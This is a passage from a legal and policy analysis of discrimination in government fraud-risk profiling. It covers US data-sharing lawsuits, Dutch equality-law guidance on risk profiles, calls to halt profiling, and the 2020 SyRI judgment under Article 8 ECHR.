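Federal agencies have also been linking far more data. Executive Order 14243, issued in March 2025, directed them to remove barriers to sharing unclassified records with one another, and sought federal access to data from state programmes that receive federal money. Its stated purpose was to find waste, fraud and abuse, but officials soon wanted to use benefit and tax records for immigration enforcement too. Several groups and states sued.

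| Records | Early rulings |
|---|---|
| Social Security | A judge restricted access by the government's cost-cutting team, known as DOGE. The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June 2025 while the case continued. |
| Medicaid | In August 2025 a judge barred the use of the suing states' data for immigration enforcement. In December he allowed the sharing of basic details, such as addresses, but not of health records. |
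| Food stamps | In October 2025 a judge stopped the Department of Agriculture from penalising the suing states for refusing to hand over recipients' data. |
| Tax | In November 2025 a judge found that the IRS had unlawfully given taxpayers' addresses to the immigration authorities, and blocked further sharing. |

These orders were provisional, and higher courts can overturn them. The four suits rely mainly on privacy and tax confidentiality laws, the procedures agencies must follow when they change policy, and limits on the conditions the federal government may attach to its funding, rather than on claims of discrimination. The transfers to immigration authorities do expose immigrants more than anyone else, but relying on these other laws was a sensible choice after *Sandoval*, because they let a court stop a transfer without evidence of motive or racial disparity.

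The Privacy Act, including its 1988 rules on computer matching, protects only US citizens and lawful permanent residents. An immigrant with a temporary visa or no legal status can't rely on it, even if the government uses her child's Medicaid file to find her. Tax returns are confidential regardless of the taxpayer's immigration status.

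## Equality law: how a risk profile is tested for discrimination

Since *Sandoval*, Americans who sue over a skewed fraud score have had to prove that officials meant to discriminate. Under European equality law, an agency can discriminate without intending to if its profile puts an ethnic group at a disadvantage and the agency can't justify the effect.

Dutch institutions have worked out in detail how equality law applies to risk profiles, mostly because of the childcare benefits affair and the student grant checks. In January 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights (College voor de Rechten van de Mens) published revised guidance, *Toetsingskader risicoprofilering*. The guidance, which does not bind courts, combines the Dutch constitution, Dutch statutes, EU directives and the European Convention on Human Rights into one test for discrimination by race or nationality.

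In the guidance, a risk profile is any set of general criteria for choosing whom to check when officials have no concrete information about an offence. It may be a trained model, a paper checklist or a single criterion in an inspector's head. The law does not forbid such profiles outright, and Dutch courts have repeatedly accepted them in principle.

### Direct and indirect distinctions

The Institute first asks whether the profile makes a distinction by race or nationality, and then whether the agency can justify it. A distinction is a difference in treatment between people in comparable situations, and it is discrimination only if it is unjustified. Every risk profile makes some distinction, because it picks certain people out of a group in which nobody is yet under suspicion. The Institute considers being picked for a check a disadvantage even if the check finds nothing, since the person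 had a higher chance than others of a penalty for the same mistake.

A risk profile makes a direct distinction if race or nationality is one of its criteria. In law, race includes skin colour, descent and ethnic origin, so a profile that uses a migration background, Somali descent or a name that doesn't sound Western makes a direct distinction by race.

Using a single fact associated with ethnicity, such as country of birth or language, is usually not enough to show ethnic discrimination. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered a Danish lender that demanded extra identification from customers born outside the EU and a few neighbouring countries. The court held that ethnic origin rests on several factors, such as language, religion and shared traditions, and cannot be determined from country of birth alone. The outcome may be different if officials deliberately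 use a single fact to pick out an ethnic group.

The distinction is indirect if neutral criteria give people of a certain race or nationality a higher chance of a check than random selection would. The Institute lists language skills, postcode, income and vocational education as known proxies. An agency that uses one of these has to justify doing so, even if nobody has measured the effect. This goes further than EU law, because the court in *Jyske Finans* required evidence that the lender's rule disadvantaged a particular ethnic group.

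| Criterion | Kind of distinction | Can an agency justify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic origin, migration background, foreign-sounding name | Direct, by race | Never in a risk profile |
| Foreign or second nationality | Direct, by nationality | Only if citizenship matters to the rule the agency is enforcing |
| Language skills, postcode, income, vocational education | Indirect, usually by race | Only under a strict test |

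### What counts as a justification

The ban on direct distinctions by race applies even if race is only one factor among several. The appeal court in The Hague ruled this in 2023 in a case about border police who took ethnicity into account when choosing whom to stop. Accurate statistics would not justify such a distinction. Even if one ethnic group did break a rule more often, the Institute considers it unjust to hold this against every member. It cites *CHEZ* (2015), in which a Bulgarian electricity company had hung the meters in a mostly Roma district six or seven metres above the ground because some people had tampered with them. The Court of Justice objected that this stigmatised all the residents, including those who had done nothing.

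Nationality is a less suspect ground, because states may legitimately treat citizens and foreigners differently in some matters. Toeslagen's Dutch/non-Dutch indicator would still fail the discrimination test, since Dutch citizenship was not a condition for childcare benefit.

An indirect distinction needs an objective justification, with a legitimate aim and suitable, necessary and proportionate means. The Institute requires agencies to prove suitability in each case by showing that their profile makes enforcement more effective. It holds that they may not use a profile that doesn't, whether or not it discriminates. A profile is necessary only if no less harmful method would achieve the aim. Proportionality means weighing all the drawbacks against the expected results. The European Court of Human Rights applies the whole test as strictly as possible where race is involved.

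Agencies often fail to justify a risk profile because they have no evidence. The Dutch probation service used OxRec, a tool for predicting reoffending, about 44,000 times a year. According to the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, the justice inspectorate found in February 2026 that OxRec contained proxies for a migration background, that the service had not justified using them, and that the software contained mistakes. The service had been warned of possible discrimination in 2020 but had done nothing concrete. It stopped using the tool after the inspectorate's report.

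### Statistics and the burden of proof

In an ordinary lawsuit, the person who makes a claim has to prove it. That rule would defeat most claims of indirect discrimination, because the agency holds the files needed to prove them. European law therefore shifts the burden of proof to the agency once the claimant has presented facts from which a court can presume discrimination. The Institute's figures provided such facts for the childcare parents.

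The leading case on statistical evidence of discrimination is *D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, which the European Court of Human Rights decided in 2007. Eighteen Roma children from Ostrava had been sent to special schools for children with learning disabilities. The placement rules did not mention ethnicity, and the children could not prove that anyone had intended to discriminate. Their lawyers instead collected figures from the city's head teachers. About 50% of Roma pupils were in special schools, compared with 1.8% of other pupils, so a Roma child was 27 times as likely to be in one.

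The Czech government questioned the figures. The court conceded that the exact percentage was hard to establish but found the number of Roma children disproportionately high, which was enough to shift the burden of proof to the government. The government pointed to the psychological tests the children had taken and to their parents' consent. The court considered the tests possibly biased and the consent poorly informed, and found a violation by thirteen votes to four. It didn't examine the eighteen children's individual cases, reasoning that as members of the group they had necessarily suffered the same treatment.

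The judgment helps people on benefits because they don't need to prove intent, imperfect statistics may be enough if the pattern is clear, and the court set no minimum ratio. But the ratio in that case was 27, which is very large, so the judgment gives little guidance on a profile that selects one group 1.3 times as often as another.

A large ratio also doesn't determine whether the agency has a justification. Weerts (2026) concludes in *Algoritmes en Discriminatie*, a study for the Institute, that quantitative methods alone can neither prove discrimination nor remedy it. This is consistent with *D.H.*, where the court used statistics only to decide who had to explain the difference.

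### An example: speaking little Dutch

Suppose a city pays welfare to 20,000 people, of whom 5,000 speak little Dutch, and has enough staff for 5,000 checks a year. It proposes to check only the people who speak little Dutch.

Language is one factor in the profile, so the distinction is probably indirect. If the city added country of birth, or if emails showed that officials had chosen language to reach Moroccan families, the distinction might be direct, and in that case the city would have no defence. Language is also on the Institute's list of proxies, so the city has to justify using it. The city's aim of paying people the right amount is legitimate.

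To show suitability, the city needs to know whether people who speak little Dutch have more errors in their files. Suppose it checks 1,000 randomly chosen people who speak little Dutch and 1,000 who speak it well. If it finds 60 errors in the first group and 50 in the second, the difference could easily be due to chance, and the criterion fails. If it finds 100 and 50, the criterion predicts errors.

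The city would then have to show that the profile is necessary. Many of those errors may come from letters and forms that people can't read, and a translated form or a phone call might prevent them with less burden on recipients. The city should also test whether a more specific criterion, such as a recent change in income, works as well.

If the criterion survives this, the city still has to weigh the benefits against the harm. Checking all 5,000 people who speak little Dutch would find about 500 errors, while 5,000 random checks would find about 310. The profile would also disturb slightly fewer honest people, 4,500 instead of about 4,690. But it would subject every honest person who speaks little Dutch to a check every year, compared with one in four under random selection, and nobody else would be checked. A court applying the strict test would probably find that 190 extra errors, most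 of them likely to be honest mistakes, do not justify that burden.

DUO's criterion of living close to one's parents has a better chance of being justified, because it bears directly on whether a student has really moved out and was the only one of DUO's criteria with consistent support in random samples. However, the commission notes that DUO did not sufficiently investigate alternatives to its profile, so even this criterion would have been hard to defend as necessary.

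### Who can use the law

The Dutch constitution forbids the government to discriminate on any ground. The General Equal Treatment Act contains the detailed rules and lets people complain to the Institute for free and without a lawyer. But the Act mainly covers relations between private parties, such as employers and job applicants. It excludes most of what the government does when it applies its own rules, such as levying taxes or stopping people on the street. According to the interior ministry's letter to parliament of 27 March, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026), lawmakers thought at the time that the constitution and the courts offered enough protection against the state.

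The exception, Article 7a, forbids distinctions by race in social protection, which includes benefits and student grants. Parents in the childcare benefits affair could therefore complain to the Institute about racial discrimination in their benefits, though a parent can't complain to it about racial discrimination in her tax assessment. Nor can a woman complain to it that her risk score was higher because of her sex, as happened in Rotterdam. An EU directive adopted in 2024 requires equality bodies to cover sex discrimination in social security, and the ministry admits that the Institute can't yet do this.

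People outside the exception can go to court, but the commission says the cost deters many of them. According to the ministry, administrative judges also look mainly at the decision itself, while the Institute can investigate the steps that led to it. This difference matters because a repayment demand may itself be correct even if the agency found the error through a discriminatory selection. The Overijssel court that rejected DUO's evidence did look at the selection, but only after the government had apologised for it.

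Poverty isn't on the Act's closed list of grounds, but income can still be relevant in a case as a proxy for ethnic origin. A poor migrant can therefore challenge a profile that targets low incomes more easily than a poor person of Dutch origin can. The constitution's open wording would allow a court to consider poverty itself, but the Institute can't apply the constitution.

A more basic obstacle is that people seldom know an agency has profiled them. A letter asking for bank statements doesn't usually explain why the recipient got it. The government has a public register of its algorithms, but agencies decide whether to register one and how to classify it. In March 2026 the register contained 1,392 algorithms. Agencies had labelled only 38 of them high-risk, and many municipalities had registered none. Since 2023 the Institute has argued that any decision based on an algorithm should state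 this and explain how the algorithm works.

Even someone who knows about the profile needs figures for the whole group, which the agency may not have. The commission wants the government to collect data on ethnic origin and other characteristics for this purpose, with people's consent and based on how they describe themselves. Voluntary answers would have the same weakness as in Britain. Linking files at the statistics office, as in the DUO investigation, avoids this weakness.

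### The plan to widen the law

In its March letter, the ministry announced a bill to extend the General Equal Treatment Act to all government action, on every ground in the Act. The government is already forbidden to discriminate, so the main change would be that the Institute and local anti-discrimination offices could take up complaints about it. The ministry expects the change to cost about €3.5 million a year. It hasn't yet decided whether to extend the separate statute on disability, and poverty would still not be a protected ground.

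Under the present Act, a direct distinction is illegal unless a statute expressly allows it. The ministry wants an open test for government action, which could weaken the law by letting an agency try to justify even a direct distinction. The ministry argues that the state serves many public interests and that nobody could list every acceptable exception in advance. That reasoning makes sense for much of government, but applying the test to benefits would replace a flat ban on racial criteria with a weighing of interests. EU law and the European Court of Human Rights would still leave almost no room for such criteria, so the practical risk is small, but leaving Article 7a as it is would be safer.

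The ministry first hoped to have a draft ready after the summer of 2026. On 2 July it postponed the draft to the first half of 2027, in another letter titled *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van BZK, 2026). That draft will only be for public consultation, so people will have to wait considerably longer before they can use the new procedure.

### Whether indirect distinction by race can be justified

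On 23 March 2026, a working group at NEN, the Dutch standards body, published for comment a draft technical agreement on how public bodies should design and test profiling algorithms. Under the draft, an agency has to show that profiling effectively serves social goals as well as the agency's own, discuss the plan with the people it affects, test the algorithm in practice and commission an independent audit before using it.

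The group could not agree on indirect distinctions by race. The majority's position implies that an agency could in theory justify one. Amnesty International, the digital rights group Bits of Freedom and Controle Alt Delete, which campaigns against ethnic profiling, replied that in practice no such justification exists for government risk profiling. They thought the agreement should concentrate on preventing distinctions instead of offering agencies this option.

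The majority has the better reading of the law, because neither the Institute nor the European courts rule out justifying indirect distinctions, however strict the test. The minority's claim is about the evidence, and the record so far supports it. Rotterdam, DUO and the probation service all used proxies for ethnic origin without showing that they needed them. Amnesty International (2026) goes further and argues that risk profiling has systematically led to human rights violations in law enforcement, social security and migration.

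If random checks always count as a less harmful alternative, no profile that affects one ethnic group more than another can be necessary. If an alternative also has to work about as well, a profile that finds many more breaches than random checks could pass. The minority's position would come close to banning profiling in welfare, because income, housing, education and family size all vary with ethnic origin. That may be a reasonable policy, but its supporters should argue for it openly.

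NEN published the final agreement in June. TNO, a Dutch research institute, helped write it. According to TNO's article *Fair profiling with algorithms?* (2026), 35 organisations took part, and the agreement is voluntary for public bodies. The agreement also covers simple rule-based profiles, many of which fall outside the EU's AI Act.

One of its minimum requirements is demographic parity, meaning that the people an algorithm selects should resemble the population it selects from. For example, says Cor Veenman, a scientist at TNO, if 10% of the population has a migration background, about 10% of those selected should too. An agency whose selection deviates significantly must justify the difference or change its approach, which seems to leave open the option the majority wanted. The selection should be compared with the people the agency could have checked. If 40% of a city's welfare recipients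 have a migration background, a selection that is also 40% is no cause for concern, even if the national figure is much lower.

### The call to stop profiling

On 7 May 2026, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme had already advised the government to take the more drastic step of stopping all current and planned data-driven profiling and using random or universal checks instead. NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026) described this as a temporary halt until safeguards are in place, but the commission's report sets no such limit. The commission accepts that the government may decide to continue profiling, in which case agencies should first have to prove that a profile is necessary and proportionate and has no discriminatory effects.

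Besides the lack of proof that profiling adds value, the commission objects that agencies tend to measure success by the number of breaches they find, although enforcement is meant to get people to follow the rules. In theory, profiling can make compliance worse, because people who don't fit the profile may expect fewer checks and take more risks. Suppose 5% of people break the rules in a group of 80,000 and in another of 20,000. An agency moves its checks to the smaller group, where the rate falls to 4%, while the rate in the larger group rises to 5.5%. The smaller group now has 200 fewer breaches and the larger group 400 more, so the total rises by 200, even though the hit rate may look good. The commission doesn't show that this has happened in welfare.

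Its claim about missing evidence fits some of the known systems better than others. By the city's own figures, random selection would have found about 11 fewer breaches per 100 checks than Rotterdam's model did. At DUO, it would have found about 35 fewer. Switching to random selection would therefore reduce detection much more in some places than in others. It would also stop officials from choosing whom to visit, as they did at DUO.

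Agencies can realistically check everyone only with some methods. They can compare every claim with payroll data, but they can't visit every home. Data matching that covers everyone can still be unfair, as it was in Michigan.

Some of those who would have to make the change object to it. Three months before the commission's report, a network of Dutch public service agencies called automated risk selection essential to their work, but stressed that it requires care (NPD's *Bestuurlijke reactie op Onderzoek naar het gebruik van geautomatiseerde risicoselectie-instrumenten door overheidsorganisaties* (2026)). Veenman makes the related point that an unbiased algorithm also fails if it produces no results. These are fair reasons not to ban every profile, but an agency must still show that its own profile works, which the Institute already considers a legal requirement.

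The privacy group Privacy First and a committee of human rights lawyers went further than the commission in a letter to parliament, *Commissiedebat 21 mei 2026 inzake Discriminatie, racisme en mensenrechten* (2026). They asked for the commission's advice to apply to companies as well, especially banks that profile customers to detect money laundering. On 10 June, Beckerman (2026) submitted a motion in the Tweede Kamer, *Motie van het lid Beckerman*, asking the government to carry out the commission's recommendations. The commission repeated its call that month in its final report, *Discriminatie doorbreken* (Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme, 2026), and also proposed a legal duty for public bodies to prevent discrimination.

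The government has not yet accepted or rejected the advice to stop. In his July letter, the interior minister, Pieter Heerma, wrote that he would respond to it together with the final report, but could not yet say when.

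## The SyRI judgment: discrimination as a privacy question

Someone who challenges a risk profile under equality law usually needs figures on whom the agency selected, and agencies seldom have or share them. The district court in The Hague had no such figures when it stopped the Dutch fraud-detection system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie, or System Risk Indication) on 5 February 2020. It ruled that the legislation on SyRI violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, partly because nobody outside the government could tell whether the system discriminated.

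### How SyRI worked

SyRI was a software-based procedure for combining government files. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the English version of the judgment, two or more public bodies could ask the minister of social affairs to run a project. The municipalities, the tax authority, the immigration service, the labour inspectorate, the employee insurance agency and the state pension agency could take part. The police and prosecutors could not supply data but could ask for the results.

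The participants could draw on 17 categories of data.

| Area | Categories |
|---|---|
| Identity and home | Identifying details such as name, birth date and sex; housing |
| Work and money | Work; taxes; property; pensions; debts; business activities |
| Public support | Benefits and subsidies; grounds for exclusion from benefits; duties to prepare for work; education grants |
| Dealings with the authorities | Fines and other sanctions; record of compliance with the law; permits; duty to take a civic integration course |
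| Health | Only whether the person has health insurance |

Dutch law imposes civic integration courses on many immigrants, so that category could reveal a migration background fairly directly.

If a city, the tax authority and the immigration service started a project in one neighbourhood, they would send their files to the Information Bureau (Inlichtingenbureau), a foundation that handles data exchange for municipalities. The bureau would join the files and replace names, addresses and citizen numbers with codes. Its computer would then compare every record with a risk model. The State told the court that each risk indicator was worth a number of points, with less common indicators worth more, and that a record became a potential hit if its total reached a cut-off. An honest household could therefore score highly because its circumstances were unusual.

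The bureau kept a separate file showing which code belonged to whom. It used this file to restore the identities of the potential hits, then sent their records to analysts at the labour inspectorate, who decided which cases deserved investigation. The minister sent the participating bodies a risk report on each person they selected, which could stay in a register for two years. The participating bodies told the minister what their investigations had found, and the inspectorate could use these findings to adjust the model, which could create a feedback loop.

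The minister announced each project in the Government Gazette but did not have to inform the people whose data it used. A person named in a risk report would learn of it only if she asked to see the register or if an investigation followed.

### The neighbourhoods

Dutch agencies had been linking files on welfare recipients for years before SyRI had its own legislation. In 2005, the Waterproof project compared water consumption with the declared living situation of welfare recipients in 65 municipalities. After the data protection authority criticised it, investigators moved such work into a closed environment called the "black box". SyRI got its legal basis in January 2014. According to van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius, parliament adopted the legislation without debate, and the government largely ignored criticism from the Council of State and the data protection authority that its proposals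 hardly limited the data.

The government ran only five projects under the new rules. Two were in Rotterdam and one each in Capelle aan den IJssel, Haarlem and, judging by the places named in HIIG's *Siri's evil sister*, Eindhoven. At the hearing the State confirmed that it had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The minister had earlier said that neighbourhood projects also served to improve living conditions and to offer help to people who avoided care.

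The projects seem to have achieved little. Appelman and colleagues cite a June 2019 Dutch newspaper report that SyRI had not uncovered a single case of fraud. Rotterdam abandoned its trial that summer.

### The lawsuit and the UN's intervention

The claimants sued in March 2018. They included the NJCM (the Dutch section of the International Commission of Jurists), two civil rights and privacy groups, an association representing psychotherapists and their patients, a national council of benefit recipients and two well-known writers. The trade union federation FNV joined them.

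The court dismissed the claim by the recipients' council because the council had no legal personality. It also dismissed the writers' claims because they had not shown a concrete connection between their own lives and SyRI's data. Few people could have shown one, since the government did not tell them whether it had processed their files. But Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the case went ahead as a challenge to the legislation itself, without anyone SyRI had flagged.

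Philip Alston, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, sent the court a brief, an unusual step in Dutch litigation. His staff had worked on it with a New York University project, according to the project director's account in Center for Human Rights and Global Justice's *Profiling the Poor in the Dutch Welfare State* (2019). Alston thought SyRI appeared to discriminate against poor people and minorities, according to DutchNews.nl's *UN rapporteur criticises Dutch system to identify social security fraud* (2019).

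The brief also covered the human right to social security, in a part that Leijten summarises in *The Dutch SyRI Case* (2020). Alston argued that a state may withdraw or reduce benefits only on reasonable grounds and with due process, and that a recipient cannot have due process if she does not know how a secret model produced her score. He added that only a small percentage of recipients commit fraud, so the others have a right not to be singled out for disproportionately intrusive monitoring.

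### Interference and legitimate aim

Under Article 8, a court first asks whether the state has interfered with private life. Here both sides agreed that it had but disagreed about how seriously. The claimants called SyRI a dragnet and said it used data mining and self-learning software. The State described a simple decision tree that compared existing records and looked for discrepancies.

The judges could not establish which description was right, because the State refused to disclose the risk model and its indicators even to them, fearing that people would adjust their behaviour. Relying on ministers' statements to parliament, the court accepted that the government was not using data mining or deep learning at the time, but noted that the legislation allowed it to start. The court also found that a risk report had a significant effect on a person even if no sanction followed, partly because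 the police could obtain the report.

An interference must also be in accordance with the law, which means people must be able to find the rules and foresee how officials will apply them. The court left this point undecided because it thought SyRI would fail at a later stage anyway. Appelman and colleagues argue that this omission lent some legitimacy to SyRI's secrecy by treating it as a defect that other safeguards could repair.

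The State easily established a legitimate aim. It cited €153 million in social security fraud and between €500 million and €1 billion in welfare fraud. The claimants did not contest these figures, but argued that SyRI could not be necessary because it had produced no results. The judges replied that a government can show a pressing social need for a measure without establishing in advance that it works.

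SyRI got past this stage under Article 8, as the court applied it, but it would have faced a harder test under equality law. Dutch equality law requires an agency to prove that its profile works, so a system with no known successes would probably have failed at once.

### Secrecy and the fair balance

The court then asked whether the legislation struck a fair balance between fighting fraud and protecting private life. It drew on *S. and Marper v. the United Kingdom* (2008), in which the European Court of Human Rights ruled against keeping the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people who had not been convicted. The European Court had said that a state claiming to be a pioneer in new technology bears a special responsibility for striking this balance. The judges in The Hague thought the same responsibility applied to SyRI, although the Dutch government had made no such claim and welfare files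 are less intimate than DNA. They reasoned that lawmakers must take more care because people find it hard to gauge what a system like SyRI does with their data.

To decide whether they had, the judges used three principles from data protection law. The first was transparency. The legislation did not reveal which facts counted as risk indicators, how the model combined them or how the inspectorate had tested it. The public had only a few examples. People could therefore hardly defend themselves against a risk report, and those without one could not find out whether the government had been right to use their data.

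The other two principles were purpose limitation and data minimisation, which require an agency to collect data for a stated purpose and use no more than it needs. The court did not object to SyRI's purpose, but it was concerned that each participating body judged only whether its own data were necessary. In the example, the tax authority would decide about tax files and the immigration service about immigration files, but no independent body would assess whether combining all the files for every household in the neighbourhood was proportionate.

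A steering group advised the minister on each project, but its advice was not binding and its members came from bodies that had an interest in catching fraud. The inspectorate sat in the group, could take part in projects and made the final selection of cases. The State had assessed the privacy risks of the legislation as a whole, before the GDPR took effect, and argued that it did not need to repeat the assessment for each project. The judges were not persuaded, since the State had run only five projects.

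The court concluded that the legislation lacked adequate safeguards and declared that the SyRI provisions had no binding effect. It left in place the general provision that lets the same bodies exchange data to fight fraud. It also refused to order the State to disclose the risk models or destroy the data it had collected, so the claimants won without learning what the risk indicators were.

### Where discrimination enters the judgment

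In paragraph 6.24, the court wrote that when the state processes personal data, the right to private life under Article 8 also entitles people to the same treatment as others in the same position, and to protection from "discrimination, stereotyping and stigmatisation". Article 8 does not mention discrimination, and the court cited no earlier judgment for this.

The court returned to this idea in paragraph 6.91 to explain why transparency was so important. Using a risk model could have discriminatory effects, intended or not, so outsiders needed to be able to check it. The judges quoted a warning from the Council of State that analysing large datasets can lead to unjustified exclusion or discrimination. They added that the minister for legal protection had acknowledged the danger in a letter to parliament in October 2019.

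Paragraph 6.92 sets out the claimants' argument that findings in a neighbourhood with a bad reputation confirm that reputation, which harms even the residents whom SyRI never flagged. Ensign and colleagues modelled the same feedback for police patrols, but the claimants add the harm of stigma.

The court accepted only part of this. In paragraph 6.93 it held that using SyRI solely in problem districts was not necessarily disproportionate. But given the amount of data and the use of risk profiles, it saw "a risk that SyRI inadvertently creates links based on bias", such as bias related to low socio-economic status or a migration background. The State had pointed out that analysts reviewed each potential hit before the minister issued a report. The judges found that insufficient because how the analysts chose was also secret.

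The court found that the legislation gave nobody a way to check whether SyRI had discriminated against anyone, whether any of its indicators was a proxy for ethnic origin, or whether the choice of districts was lawful. It did not find that SyRI had failed on any of these points. The legislation violated the right to private life, and the risk of discrimination made its secrecy harder to justify.

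Leijten thinks the court gave discrimination little attention and at most a limited role in weighing proportionality. The judgment does discuss it in only a few paragraphs, but discrimination is the main reason the court gave for wanting to inspect the model before trusting the analysts' review. Without it, the State could have argued more easily that a human check was enough.

### Suing over a risk

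Under the court's approach, the claimants did not need evidence they could not have obtained. Showing that the student finance agency's checks were unevenly distributed required a list of the selected students and a statistics office's data on where their parents were born. The SyRI claimants had neither the indicators nor a list of people with risk reports, and most of those people did not know they were on it.

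The claimants had to show only that a system of this kind could discriminate and that the legislation contained no verifiable safeguard. The State's failure to disclose how SyRI worked then counted against it. Such a claim can also succeed early in a system's use. SyRI had been used in only five projects, while Toeslagen's model for childcare benefits scored parents for six years. If a court had applied the same reasoning to that model in 2013, the government would have had to provide a safeguard, such as disclosing the model's scorecards, which included a line for Dutch nationality.

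Because the SyRI victory was based on secrecy, the government can answer it by disclosing how a system works without changing whom it selects. Poor households in France still get higher risk scores although the formula is public. The Dutch student finance agency's criteria were public for eleven years before anyone seriously investigated their effect on students with a migration background. The SyRI judgment does not require agencies to produce figures on whom they select.

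Appelman and colleagues make a related objection. They welcome the court's attention to racism and class, but fear that treating them as matters of transparency and safeguards suggests that discrimination has a technical solution. As they read the judgment, publishing the indicators would have neutralised the risk because others could then have analysed them. That seems too optimistic, since somebody would still have to do the analysis and a court would still have to act on it. Rachovitsa and Johann (2022), in *The Human Rights Implications of the Use of AI*, likewise doubt whether data protection, human rights law and rules on algorithmic accountability are well suited to dealing with discriminatory effects.

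### Why the court did not apply Article 14

Article 14 requires states to secure the Convention's rights without discrimination on any ground, such as sex, race, national or social origin, property or "other status". It applies only to matters within the scope of another Convention right, but the state need not have violated that other right.

For example, suppose a clear and proportionate law lets officials inspect the bank statements of benefit recipients. The inspections interfere with private life, but Article 8 permits them. If officials inspect only the statements of people of Moroccan descent, they violate Article 14 in combination with Article 8, even though each inspection would be lawful on its own. Protocol 12 to the Convention, which the Netherlands has ratified, extends the ban on discrimination to all rights that national law grants.

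The simplest reason the court did not apply Article 14 is that the claimants did not invoke it. They relied on Article 8, the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy, similar provisions in other treaties, and the GDPR. They argued at length that SyRI was discriminatory, but did so to show that it violated the right to private life.

Invoking Article 14 might not have changed much either. When the European Court of Human Rights has already found a violation of another right, it often leaves the discrimination complaint unexamined. Scholars and many of the court's own judges have criticised this, according to Strasbourg Observers (2025). In *Lăcătuş v. Switzerland* (2021), a woman complained that Geneva's ban on begging discriminated against her for being poor and for being Roma. *Begging the Question* (2022) explains that the court ruled unanimously that the ban violated Article 8,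 then declined to consider Article 14. The judges in The Hague at least gave the danger of discrimination some weight.

Yet the claimants may have missed a good argument. They could not prove anything about the secret risk model, but the choice of districts was public, and that choice can produce a disparity even if the model is neutral. Suppose a city has two districts of 10,000 people each, and 60% of the people in the first and 20% in the second have a migration background. The city uses SyRI only in the first district, where it flags 200 people without regard to origin, so about 120 of them have a migration background. Across the whole city, about 1.5% of the 8,000 people with a migration background are flagged, more than twice the rate of about 0.7% among the 12,000 others.

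The claimants could have calculated the real ratio from population statistics and used it to argue that the State had to justify its choice. The State would have replied that it used SyRI where the problems were. That may have been true, but the State would have needed evidence, and there was little in SyRI's record. Article 14, unlike the Dutch equality statute, would also have let the claimants argue directly about poverty, because its grounds include property and social origin.

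### Profiling cases in Strasbourg

The European Court of Human Rights has since applied the two articles together to police profiling. In *Basu v. Germany* (2022), officers checked the identity papers of a German man of Indian origin and his daughter on a train from the Czech Republic. He said they were the only people with dark skin in the carriage. An officer told him the check was random. The German courts refused to examine whether he had been stopped because of his skin colour, holding that he no longer had a legitimate interest in a ruling.

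The Strasbourg court held that not every identity check is serious enough to affect private life, but that a check does if the person has an arguable claim that the police chose him because of his physical or ethnic characteristics. Germany therefore had a duty to investigate the claim, and it violated Article 14 in combination with Article 8 by failing to do so. Without a proper investigation, the court could not determine whether the officers had discriminated.

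This resembles the SyRI judgment in two ways. In both cases the state lost because it had made it impossible to find out whether discrimination had occurred. The link that the Dutch judges made in paragraph 6.24 also has some support in Strasbourg case law, where a discriminatory choice of target can bring a minor intrusion within the scope of private life. The Dutch judges could have cited *Aksu v. Turkey* (2012), in which the Grand Chamber had already accepted that negative stereotyping of an ethnic group can, if it is serious enough, affect the private life of its members.

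*Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024) went further. Police at Zurich's main station stopped a black Swiss man, who refused to identify himself and was fined. The Strasbourg court ruled that the Swiss courts had not properly examined whether the stop was discriminatory. It also found enough evidence to presume discrimination, including reports by human rights bodies about racial profiling by the Swiss police, and held that the government had not rebutted the presumption.

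These cases help people who know that an official has singled them out. A passenger can see who else in the carriage had to show papers, but a resident of Hillesluis, one of the two Rotterdam neighbourhoods in a SyRI project, could not see which of her neighbours had a risk report, or whether she had one herself. The Dutch judges' approach is more useful for secret scoring than the one in *Basu*, because it does not require anyone to notice a particular act of discrimination.

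### How much the judgment decided

Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius call the court's connection between non-discrimination and private life innovative, but they think the immediate effects of the judgment are small. It concerned one set of rules, and a similar system might survive if the government were more open about it. The text of the judgment supports this view. The State had cited earlier rulings in which the highest Dutch court for social security cases accepted linking data to select people for checks. The Hague judges did not dispute those rulings, but treated SyRI as different because each earlier case concerned a limited set of data and profiles with objective criteria.

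The reasoning also has technical flaws. The court used GDPR principles to interpret Article 8, assuming that the Convention protects personal data at least as well as EU law does. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius say the reverse is true, because the Convention sets a minimum that EU law must meet. The Strasbourg court also does not treat every use of personal data as a matter of private life. Being listed in a phone book, for instance, does not necessarily intrude on anyone's private life. They consider the mistake harmless in practice. Appelman and colleagues also find the link between the two legal systems poorly argued, and suggest that the court may have preferred the Convention because it is more flexible and let the court avoid technical questions about the GDPR.

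Leijten regrets that the case was framed around privacy. She accepts that the claimants had good reasons for this, since Dutch courts may not test acts of parliament against the constitution and usually cannot apply treaties on social rights directly. But she worries that a victory for privacy hides what was at stake for people who depend on benefits.

Others expected more of the judgment. Alston called it a strong precedent for other courts to follow, in a statement reproduced in Scoop's *Landmark ruling by Dutch court stops govt spying attempts* (2020), and the Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Dutch Court Provides Valuable Precedent for Human Rights* agreed. The government announced in April 2020 that it would not appeal. This ended SyRI, but it also meant that no higher court considered whether private life includes protection from discrimination, and a district court's view does not bind other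 courts.

### The data-sharing law and later rulings

Soon after the judgment, the Dutch government proposed a broader law on data processing by partnerships of public bodies, the Wet gegevensverwerking door samenwerkingsverbanden (WGS), which critics called "Super SyRI". It provides a framework for partnerships to share and analyse data to combat financial crime, money laundering and organised crime, and to handle complex cases involving care and public safety. It did not initially cover welfare fraud, but the version that reached the Senate by 2021 allowed the government to add partnerships by decree, including in social welfare.

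The organisations behind the SyRI case told the Senate that the bill was a blueprint for more scandals like the childcare benefits affair. Appelman and colleagues based a more specific objection on the special responsibility that the court had described. They argued that if a government must take extra care to balance each new system against private life, parliament should debate that system in detail, which it cannot do if the law leaves most details to decrees. The Senate nevertheless passed the bill in June 2024, after several rounds of changes, and it took effect in March 2025.

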